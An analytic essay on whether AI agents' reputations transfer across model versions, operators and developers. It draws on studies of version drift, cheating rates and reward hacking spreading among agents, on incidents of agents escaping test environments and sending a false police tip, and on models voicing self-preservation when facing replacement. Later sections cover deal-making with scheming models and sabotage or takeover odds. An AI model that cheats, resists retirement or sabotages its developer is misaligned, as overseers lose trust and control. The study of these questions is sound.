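Once the developer withdraws the old model, it makes no more deals, and its record is useful only as evidence about similar models. The developer keeps its name, its training methods, its logs of what the old model did and its liability for those actions. The developer also earns money from the successor, so it has a reason to protect the successor's reputation. The principal keeps the account's ratings, its contracts and the instructions it wrote, and it also benefits if suppliers trust the new model.

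Suppose the suppliers attribute 50% of the agent's good conduct to the wholesaler's instructions, 30% to the way the developer trains its models and 20% to this particular model. Then 80% of their trust should carry over after an update from the same developer, but only 50% if the wholesaler switches to another developer. With two changes a year and a ρ of 0.10, the account's reputation is worth 2.0 times its yearly earnings if the changes are updates and 0.91 times if they are switches.

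These percentages are invented. The real ones depend on how closely new models resemble old ones and on how much instructions matter, and researchers have some evidence on both.

### How well one version predicts the next

Research on version drift, meaning changes in behaviour from one version to the next, began with models that have long been unavailable. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks.

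In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 requests for harmful content to four models and later to their successors. The table shows how often each model produced something harmful, averaged over requests with and without images.

| Family | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | under 3% | about 20% |
| **GPT** | 6% | 27% |
| **Qwen** | 34% | 34% |
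| **Pixtral** | 68% | 55% |

(The paper's summary gives smaller changes, such as 10% for Claude, which don't match these rates.)

The order of the families stayed the same, but the gaps between them shrank. Pixtral went from 40 points above the average to 21 above, and Claude from about 25 points below to 14 below. Across the four families, roughly half of a model's difference from the average persisted in its successor. If observers keep half their trust at each replacement, the reputation of a model that lasts 16 months is worth 2.1 times its yearly earnings, compared with 10 times if successors inherit all of that trust.

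Four model families are too few for a reliable estimate, and helping a user do harm differs from cheating a trading partner. The successors of the Claude and GPT models also refused fewer requests outright, so part of their increase may reflect a deliberate choice to make them less cautious.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring the conduct that matters for reputation. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

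| Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| **Google** | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

The developer's name is only a weak guide to how often a particular model cheats, although OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. A supplier who knows only that an agent runs on a Google model can't tell whether to expect cheating in one run out of twelve or in five out of eight. Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5, but the margin of error is wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

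Some faults persist from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several security incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both traits in its reports on earlier models. Other faults are common across the industry. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If every model shares a fault, replacing one with another hardly changes what a counterparty should expect.

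Drift also varies with the kind of work. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave several Claude versions the same programming tasks. Code for database queries and logins was mostly stable across versions, while code for tasks with structured data changed more. After an update, an agent's record could therefore still be a good guide to one part of its job but a poor guide to another.

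### When is it still the same model?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Agents with identical weights can behave very differently, so matching weights are not enough to show that two agents are the same.

#### The same weights under new instructions

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how two OpenAI models respond to a user who shows signs of delusion or believes in conspiracies. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some in the ChatGPT app and some through the developer interface. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the developer interface, for instance by flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

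Kirgis and colleagues assume, from OpenAI's documentation, that the app and the interface use the same underlying models. If so, the difference between them comes from what surrounds the model, such as hidden instructions and filters. A record earned under one set of instructions is then weak evidence of how the model will behave under another, and whoever wrote the instructions deserves the credit or blame for the difference.

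#### A small fine-tune

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often on a company's own data. It can change the model's behaviour far beyond the intended task. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

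A fine-tuned agent could therefore appear to deserve its old record until someone turns off its reasoning to save money. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so ordinary updates may cause less of it. But a business that fine-tunes a model has changed it in ways the original developer may never see, and has a weaker claim to the developer's reputation.

#### A new model under an old name

Kirgis and colleagues also tested one of OpenAI's model names twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Customers could tell from the "latest" at the end of the name that the model might change, but not when.

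When a model is replaced without notice, its successor at first inherits the whole record, as the buyer does when a firm's name is secretly sold. But counterparties who know that such replacements happen will trust every name a little less.

#### An old model under another operator

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can keep running the model after the developer has replaced it. The model keeps the habits it learned in training, so its old record still has some predictive value. But the new operator chooses its instructions, tools and safeguards, so it may behave differently.

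Safeguards can greatly change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards included in the released versions, so the incidents are imperfect evidence about the product customers use. Similarly, a good record earned with safeguards is imperfect evidence about an operator who removes them. A new operator can reasonably cite the model's earlier test results, but should not inherit the old operator's customer ratings.

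#### Thousands of copies sharing one record

Pooling the records of many copies reveals misconduct that is hard to see in separate records. If a model cheats in 1% of its deals, an account with ten deals has about a 90% chance of a clean record. A thousand such accounts together will show about 100 cases of cheating.

The pooled figure is less precise than it looks, because copies influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On new problems, 70% of these agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

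Cheating therefore comes in clusters. If 10,000 deals come from groups of 100 agents, and the correlation between any two agents in a group is 0.3, the deals provide only as much information as about 330 independent ones. Vaid's results also mean that a model's record from working alone may be of little use in predicting how it behaves in a team.

A shared record also weakens each principal's reason to behave well. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one of them gains 50,000 by having its agent defraud a supplier. If suppliers then offer worse terms to every agent that runs on the model, and this costs each business 100, the businesses lose 100,000 in total, but the one that cheated loses only 100. As with other collective reputations, members who did nothing wrong bear the rest. Suppliers can avoid this only if they can also tell which account cheated and who is responsible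 for it.

### What credentials and version records can prove

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that a credential can identify.

| Credential for | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | The trained weights | How instructions change its behaviour |
| **The agent** | Its instructions, tools and permissions | Whether someone has manipulated the instructions |
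| **The running process** | Which program is running, and where | What the program will do next |
| **The delegation** | Who authorised the agent to act | Who is accountable when agents delegate to further agents |

Developers usually publish a description of each model, called a model card, but the card doesn't prove that an account is running the model it describes. Many organisations can't tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 22% treated agents as having identities of their own, while 46% ran them on shared access keys.

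A dishonest operator can exploit an agent's good reputation by replacing its model. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. They propose combining a digital fingerprint of the model, continuing checks on its behaviour, a cryptographic identity and a human owner who is liable.

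Fingerprints and behavioural checks cover each other's weaknesses. A fingerprint changes completely after even a trivial fine-tune, so it shows that the weights are different but not whether the behaviour is. It also stays the same if an operator registers one model and runs another. Behavioural checks can catch that, but only if the two models behave differently enough. Five of Gray Swan's test runs would almost certainly expose an operator who replaced GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash. But an observer would need about 600 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling one that cheats in 4.1% of runs from one that cheats in 8.0%.

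#### Pinned versions

Many developers let customers pin a version by choosing a dated release that should stay the same until the developer retires it. Customers can then test a successor before adopting it. Counterparties benefit only if the account shows them which version it is using.

Pinning a model version may also be less reliable than it appears. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o evaluated other agents. The measured effect was strong in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The study concludes that only a silent update could explain the change. A fault in the experiment might also explain the repeated exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same.

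#### Published changes

A public record of what changed would help counterparties decide how much trust to carry over. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which two consecutive versions choose different types of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the type of response changes for 12 of 200 requests, this drift is 6%.

That figure means little without a baseline. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that two runs of the same version differed in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for the other, so a drift of 6% could be chance. The measure also doesn't detect changes in what an answer says, so an agent that used to quote honest prices and now invents them would show no drift.

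An independent tester can fill part of the gap. Gray Swan publishes a separate report for each release and a log of changes to its results, so a counterparty who knows the version can look up its report. The company says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers.

#### What users notice

Users sometimes make clear that they don't regard a successor as the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. The developer and the product's name had not changed, so these users evidently valued something about GPT-4o itself.

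Users' loyalty to GPT-4o does not show that it was more trustworthy than GPT-5. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o displayed three times as much harmful behaviour in the ChatGPT app as GPT-5 did. Some users may have wanted back the flattery that made it worse. An agent's counterparties have different interests from its users, so they might welcome an update that its users dislike.

### Who answered for two incidents

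In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

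OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, the break-in reflects less on OpenAI in particular and more on the industry, whose collective reputation would suffer. The court has not yet decided the case, but OpenAI could not escape it by retiring the models involved, because the complaint concerns how the company develops and tests its models.

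The other incident was much less serious. Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police directed their criticism at "technology companies". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

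Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access in its internal tests and began to change its training, so some of the consequences will affect Haiku's successors.

In both incidents, outsiders blamed the developer, but each developer was also the principal, running its own model for its own purposes. So the cases don't show who would have been held responsible if a customer had been the principal. The law doesn't settle this either, since Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026.

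The incidents also show how much outsiders depend on the developer to find misconduct. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days later. In its investigation of the earlier security incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August 2026 it found a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident therefore could not have affected anyone's trust in Claude for about seven months, during which newer models came out.

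### Should the developer carry the record?

In some ways, it makes sense to attach the record to the developer. The developer outlasts its models, has money to lose and decides how to train the next version. It also earns money from all the copies, so it has reason to prevent a fraud that would benefit one principal and harm the other 999. If the record belonged only to the model, the developer could retire an offender and start again with a clean name, much as a cheat can discard a damaged account.

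The main objection is that a developer's name spreads the blame for one model's behavior across all of its models. Suppose a developer has ten equally popular models and one of them starts to cheat. If customers judge only the developer's average, their trust in all ten models, including the nine honest ones, will fall by a tenth of what the cheating model deserves. The developer's total loss is the same as if customers had blamed the right model, provided they respond in proportion. In practice, they may not notice a small change in an average, and then the developer loses nothing. Even if they do notice, they can't tell which model to avoid, and the team that built it bears little of the loss.

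Observers can reduce this problem by starting from the developer's record and giving more weight to the new model's own record as evidence accumulates. Suppose a developer's models have cheated in 10% of test runs on average, and an observer counts that history as 50 runs. If a new version cheats in 2 of its first 50 runs, the observer's estimate for it is (5 + 2)/100, or 7%. If it cheats in 20 of its first 500 runs, the estimate falls to 4.5%. When a developer's models differ as much as Google's do, its history should count for less, perhaps only a few runs.

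Having customers judge each version separately solves the problem of prediction, and the developer can still remain liable for every version. This works only if counterparties know which version they are dealing with, so developers and principals would have to disclose it.

Making the developer solely responsible would create a different problem, because principals could then write ruthless instructions without being held responsible for the results. If the wholesaler's agent breaks a contract soon after an update, both the new model and the wholesaler's instructions are possible causes. An investigator could run the old model many times under the same instructions. If it usually keeps the contract, the update is the more likely cause, but if it breaks the contract as often as the new model does, the instructions are more likely. This test is possible only if someone has kept a working copy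 of the old model.

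## Whether a model has a stake in its successor

The developer and the principal both gain from a successor's good reputation, but the model that makes today's decisions earns nothing. Whether it has its own incentive link, meaning a stake in what its successor will earn, depends on what it cares about. Here, a model "cares about" an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it has experiences.

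### A model with a month left

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent runs on a model that will retire in a month. The account's reputation with suppliers brings in 100,000 a year. The developer replaces its models every 16 months on average, each successor inherits 90% of the reputation, and the wholesaler discounts the future at 10% a year. The reputation is therefore worth about 8,000 before the model retires and another 510,000 afterwards. The agent can break a contract to gain the wholesaler 50,000, but this would destroy the reputation.

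The table shows what the breach would gain and lose, by the standards of four different models.

| What the model cares about | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own continued operation** | 0 | 0 |
| **Its goals, which later models are 50% likely to share** | 50,000 | 263,000 |
| **The wholesaler's interests** | 50,000 | 518,000 |
| **Only the current order** | 50,000 | 0 |

A model that cares only about its own operation has no reason to protect its successor's reputation, but it also has no reason to break the contract for the wholesaler's 50,000. It would break the contract if doing so delayed its retirement. It might even prefer its successor to have a bad reputation, because disappointed customers sometimes ask for the old model back, as users of GPT-4o did.

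The second model wants its goals pursued, whoever pursues them. Suppose it wants the account's profits spent on recycled packaging and can spend them that way while it is in charge. It should keep the contract if later models are at least 8% likely to share this goal. If it expects them to spend the money on something it opposes, a good reputation would help them work against its goals.

The third model keeps the contract, as any faithful agent of a patient owner would. The developer's interests could restrain a model in the same way if the breach would lose the developer enough sales. The fourth model breaks the contract for any gain, however small, unless its instructions or training forbid it. A successor's reputation therefore restrains a retiring model most reliably when the model cares about its principal and not about itself, and announcing the retirement date does not weaken that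 restraint.

### What models say about being replaced

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a welfare assessment, which tried to find out what a model prefers and how it responds to its circumstances. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), in tests with fictional scenarios, Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values, and misbehaved when it had no other option. Because it reacted more strongly to a successor with different values, Opus 4 resembles the second model in the table more than the first.

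Newer models more readily say they accept replacement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes automated interviews with 41 opening questions, each repeated about 25 times. Self-preservation was largely absent from the model's stronger views. Opus 5 gave an average rating of 4.66 when asked about aspects of its situation that might trouble it, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a similar average of 4.41. In longer interviews, Mythos 5.1 accepted retirement as long as Anthropic kept its weights, but would not consent to their deletion if keeping them was feasible.

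Replacement still seems to be among the less welcome topics. *Model Welfare*, a summary of the assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports ratings by seven Claude models on 18 topics. Most ratings were between 3 and 5, and the lowest were for retirement and for having no say over successors.

Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, and asked the company to standardise the interviews and help users who had grown attached to a model. Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring, but added, "I deeply hope that my 'spark' will endure in some form". That sounds like concern for a successor, although one sentence from an interview is weak evidence of how a model would act.

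Models' choices might reveal more than interviews. Anthropic asked models to choose between a change to their own circumstances and an improvement in how well they help users. Input into its successor's development was one of Opus 5's highest priorities. Opus 5 chose the change to its circumstances in 41% of trades, more often than any other model tested, and Mythos 5.1 chose it in 25%. In 71% of the cases where Mythos 5.1 chose the change, it reasoned that users would also benefit. Without those cases, its rate falls to 13%. Both models almost never accepted more than trivial harm to others in exchange for such a change.

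These results fit a model that cares mostly about the people it serves, like the third one in the table. But the choices were hypothetical; some, for example, involved preventing a large cyberattack. Wanting a say in a successor's development is also different from having a stake in its reputation. A more direct test would be to tell an agent that its model is about to be retired, vary whether the successor inherits the account's ratings, and give the agent a chance to cheat.

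Training changes these attitudes. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Opus 5's answers overwhelmingly favoured making its continued existence depend less on economic viability. The finished model's answers described its position as "structurally precarious" but not an injustice. Anthropic wants to train models to regard retirement more positively, which should give them less reason to resist it. But threatening to withdraw a model for bad behaviour is a weaker deterrent if the model doesn't mind being retired.

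### What Anthropic preserves

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

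A preserved model is not usually kept running. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that a retired Claude model is normally no longer available to the public. Opus 3 is an exception, and paying users can still use it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", and the company gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The company has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

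Anthropic also has an internal environment in which all earlier Claude models run and interact. Mythos 5.1 had mixed views about it and thought preserving the weights mattered more than continuing to run the models.

### Does preservation lengthen a model's horizon?

A stored model does nothing and receives nothing, so storage gives it a reason to behave well only if the developer might run it again and misconduct would make that less likely. Suppose a model values its own operation, discounts future operation at 10% a year and has a month left before it is stored. If there is a 10% chance that the developer will restore it in five years and run it for ten, that chance is worth 0.38 years of operation today, more than four times as much as the remaining month.

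However, Anthropic's promise covers every released model, no matter how it behaved. A model can't lose its place in the archive by cheating, so the promise gives it no reason to treat suppliers honestly. The promise may still make the model less inclined to resist retirement, which is one of Anthropic's aims.

Anthropic is more selective about which models it restores, and it chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers found its character compelling. A model with a stake in being restored would therefore have a reason to make itself popular with users, which could mean flattering them or cheating suppliers on their behalf.

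A commenter on a copy of Mowshowitz's essay, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. This would help only if a model regards the restarted copy as itself. Anthropic's welfare assessments treat each instance, a single running copy of the model, as what may have interests. An instance's horizon may end with its conversation, and a new copy started years later would not remember that conversation unless someone had saved it. Opus 5 volunteered that it did not care about reaching the end of its context window, the limit on how much text it can handle at once.

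For now, preserving a model mainly keeps a record of it. Investigators can test how the stored model would have behaved, and a developer that owes the model something can still try to give it what it is owed.

### Promises from developers to models

A model with its own goals might reveal them, or stop holding back on safety research, if it expected something in return. But a model can't sue a developer for breaking a promise, so it has to judge the developer by its record.

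Here the developer is the long-lived player, and each new model is a counterparty that deals with it for a short time. Later models only need to treat the developer's past conduct as evidence of how it will treat them; they don't have to care about their predecessors. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the developer always keeps its promises, and they accept a deal once they think it is more than 50% likely to keep its word. Six kept promises are then enough for them to accept a deal, by the same reasoning as for the firm with the customised product.

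If a model refuses a deal, though, later models can't learn whether the developer would have kept it. The developer therefore has to start with promises that don't require a model's agreement, such as preserving its weights. If it keeps one such promise for each new version and releases five versions a year, it needs a little over a year to earn the models' trust, provided that each version learns what happened to the previous ones.

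#### What trust is worth

*Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and co-authors, gives an example of the possible gains from cooperation. In the example, if an early model whose goals conflict with its developer's sabotages the developer's work, it has a 1% chance of gaining control of the future, humans have a 50% chance of staying in control, and later AI systems have a 49% chance of taking over. If the early model cooperates, the chance that humans stay in control rises to 90%.

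Suppose this model wants as large a share of future resources as possible, and the developer promises it a share if it cooperates and humans stay in control. A model that fully trusts the developer should accept any share above 1.1%. If it thinks the developer is 25% likely to keep the promise, that threshold rises to 4.4%, and if it thinks the chance is 5%, the threshold is 22%. Offering more only partly makes up for distrust, because a very generous offer is harder to believe.

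The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would rely more on courts. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AI systems can benefit from many small trades. A model would still need evidence that courts enforce such contracts. Until the law changes, Stastny and co-authors suggest that a foundation could hold the money, with trustees who represent the model's interests. The model would then have to trust the trustees more than the developer.

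#### How a later model could learn of kept promises

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies to make developers' promises to models more credible. Developers would not offer models fake deals. They would choose a special string of characters, always be honest with a model when that string is present, and filter it out of users' messages. They would also compensate models that were harmed by helping them, especially models they had deceived.

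Finnveden wants developers to announce these policies publicly. People would discuss them online, and later models would be trained on those discussions. A capable model might recognise that nobody could easily have faked so much material.

Past experiments are also part of this record. In one, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal that its goals differed from its developer's. Finnveden says this set a good precedent because the main promises to Claude were kept. But the prompt also contained false statements about Anthropic's training. In an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", researchers presented a model with a similar situation and did not follow through when it confessed.

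Anthropic has acted on some requests from retiring models. After the interview with Sonnet 3.6, it standardised the process and published a support page for users. Such actions may influence other models. When Claude Mythos 5 learned of the internal environment for old models, it said this "changes how I relate to my own eventual deprecation".

Models also seem to favor more promises from their developers. Anthropic let Mythos 5.1 edit the constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In 52% of sessions, the model added commitments by Anthropic, such as one to tell Claude when and why the company retrains it.

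### Objections to relying on a developer's record

#### Developers choose what models learn

A developer could break a promise and then remove every mention of it from the next model's training data. Sellers who erase their bad reviews create a similar problem, because customers then learn little from a clean record.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that developers have, in one way or another, selected everything a model has seen. Under the policy, a developer would promise not to filter its own violations out of the training data. It would also publish a quarterly compliance report and protect whistleblowers.

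A model that distrusts the developer has little reason to believe these promises either. They are useful mainly because employees, journalists and customers can notice when the developer breaks them. The developer's reputation with people thus supports its reputation with models. This may not be enough when a lot is at stake. A commenter on a copy of Finnveden's essay, *Being honest with AIs*, wouldn't lend anyone a million dollars on good faith alone, and argues that high stakes require "a contract with real bite". The commenter thinks a public promise partly meets this requirement, because breaking it would damage the developer's reputation.

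Safety testing causes a related problem, because developers routinely put models in invented situations. If 99 of every 100 offers a model receives are tests, it should think the next offer has only a 1% chance of being real, however reliably the developer honours real ones. The special string would let the model tell real offers from tests, but only if developers never used it in a test. Finnveden points out that developers would therefore have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible input and being able to communicate credibly with it.

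#### Models may not report their preferences reliably

A promise can change a model's conduct only if it offers something the model values. In interviews, 94% of Mythos 5.1's responses included a warning that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and 90% included a warning that it had little ability to examine its own states. A version from partway through training said it would soften criticism of Anthropic because "the audience is also the trainer".

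In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if it had learned in training how to answer them. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted.

Anthropic considers it valid to worry that training may have distorted models' answers. But it suspects that models raise this concern because it appears in their training data, so it doesn't treat their warnings as evidence of distortion. Three instances of Mythos 5.1 read a draft of this argument, and all disagreed with it. The consistency of a model's answers doesn't show whether they are true, because training could make false answers just as consistent as true ones.

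Finnveden suggests giving a model real resources, such as computing time, and watching how it uses them. Its choices would be better evidence than an interview, but the model must first believe that the choices are real and that the developer won't use the results against it.

Developers could also save models' weights now and pay the models later, once researchers better understand what models want. Forethought's draft requires the developer to keep the weights of models it deploys, but makes no firm commitment to pay. Even a guaranteed payment might come too late to influence a model. A model with a discount rate of 10% a year would value a payment due in 20 years at only about 15% of the same payment today, and a model that cares only about its current task would place no value on it.
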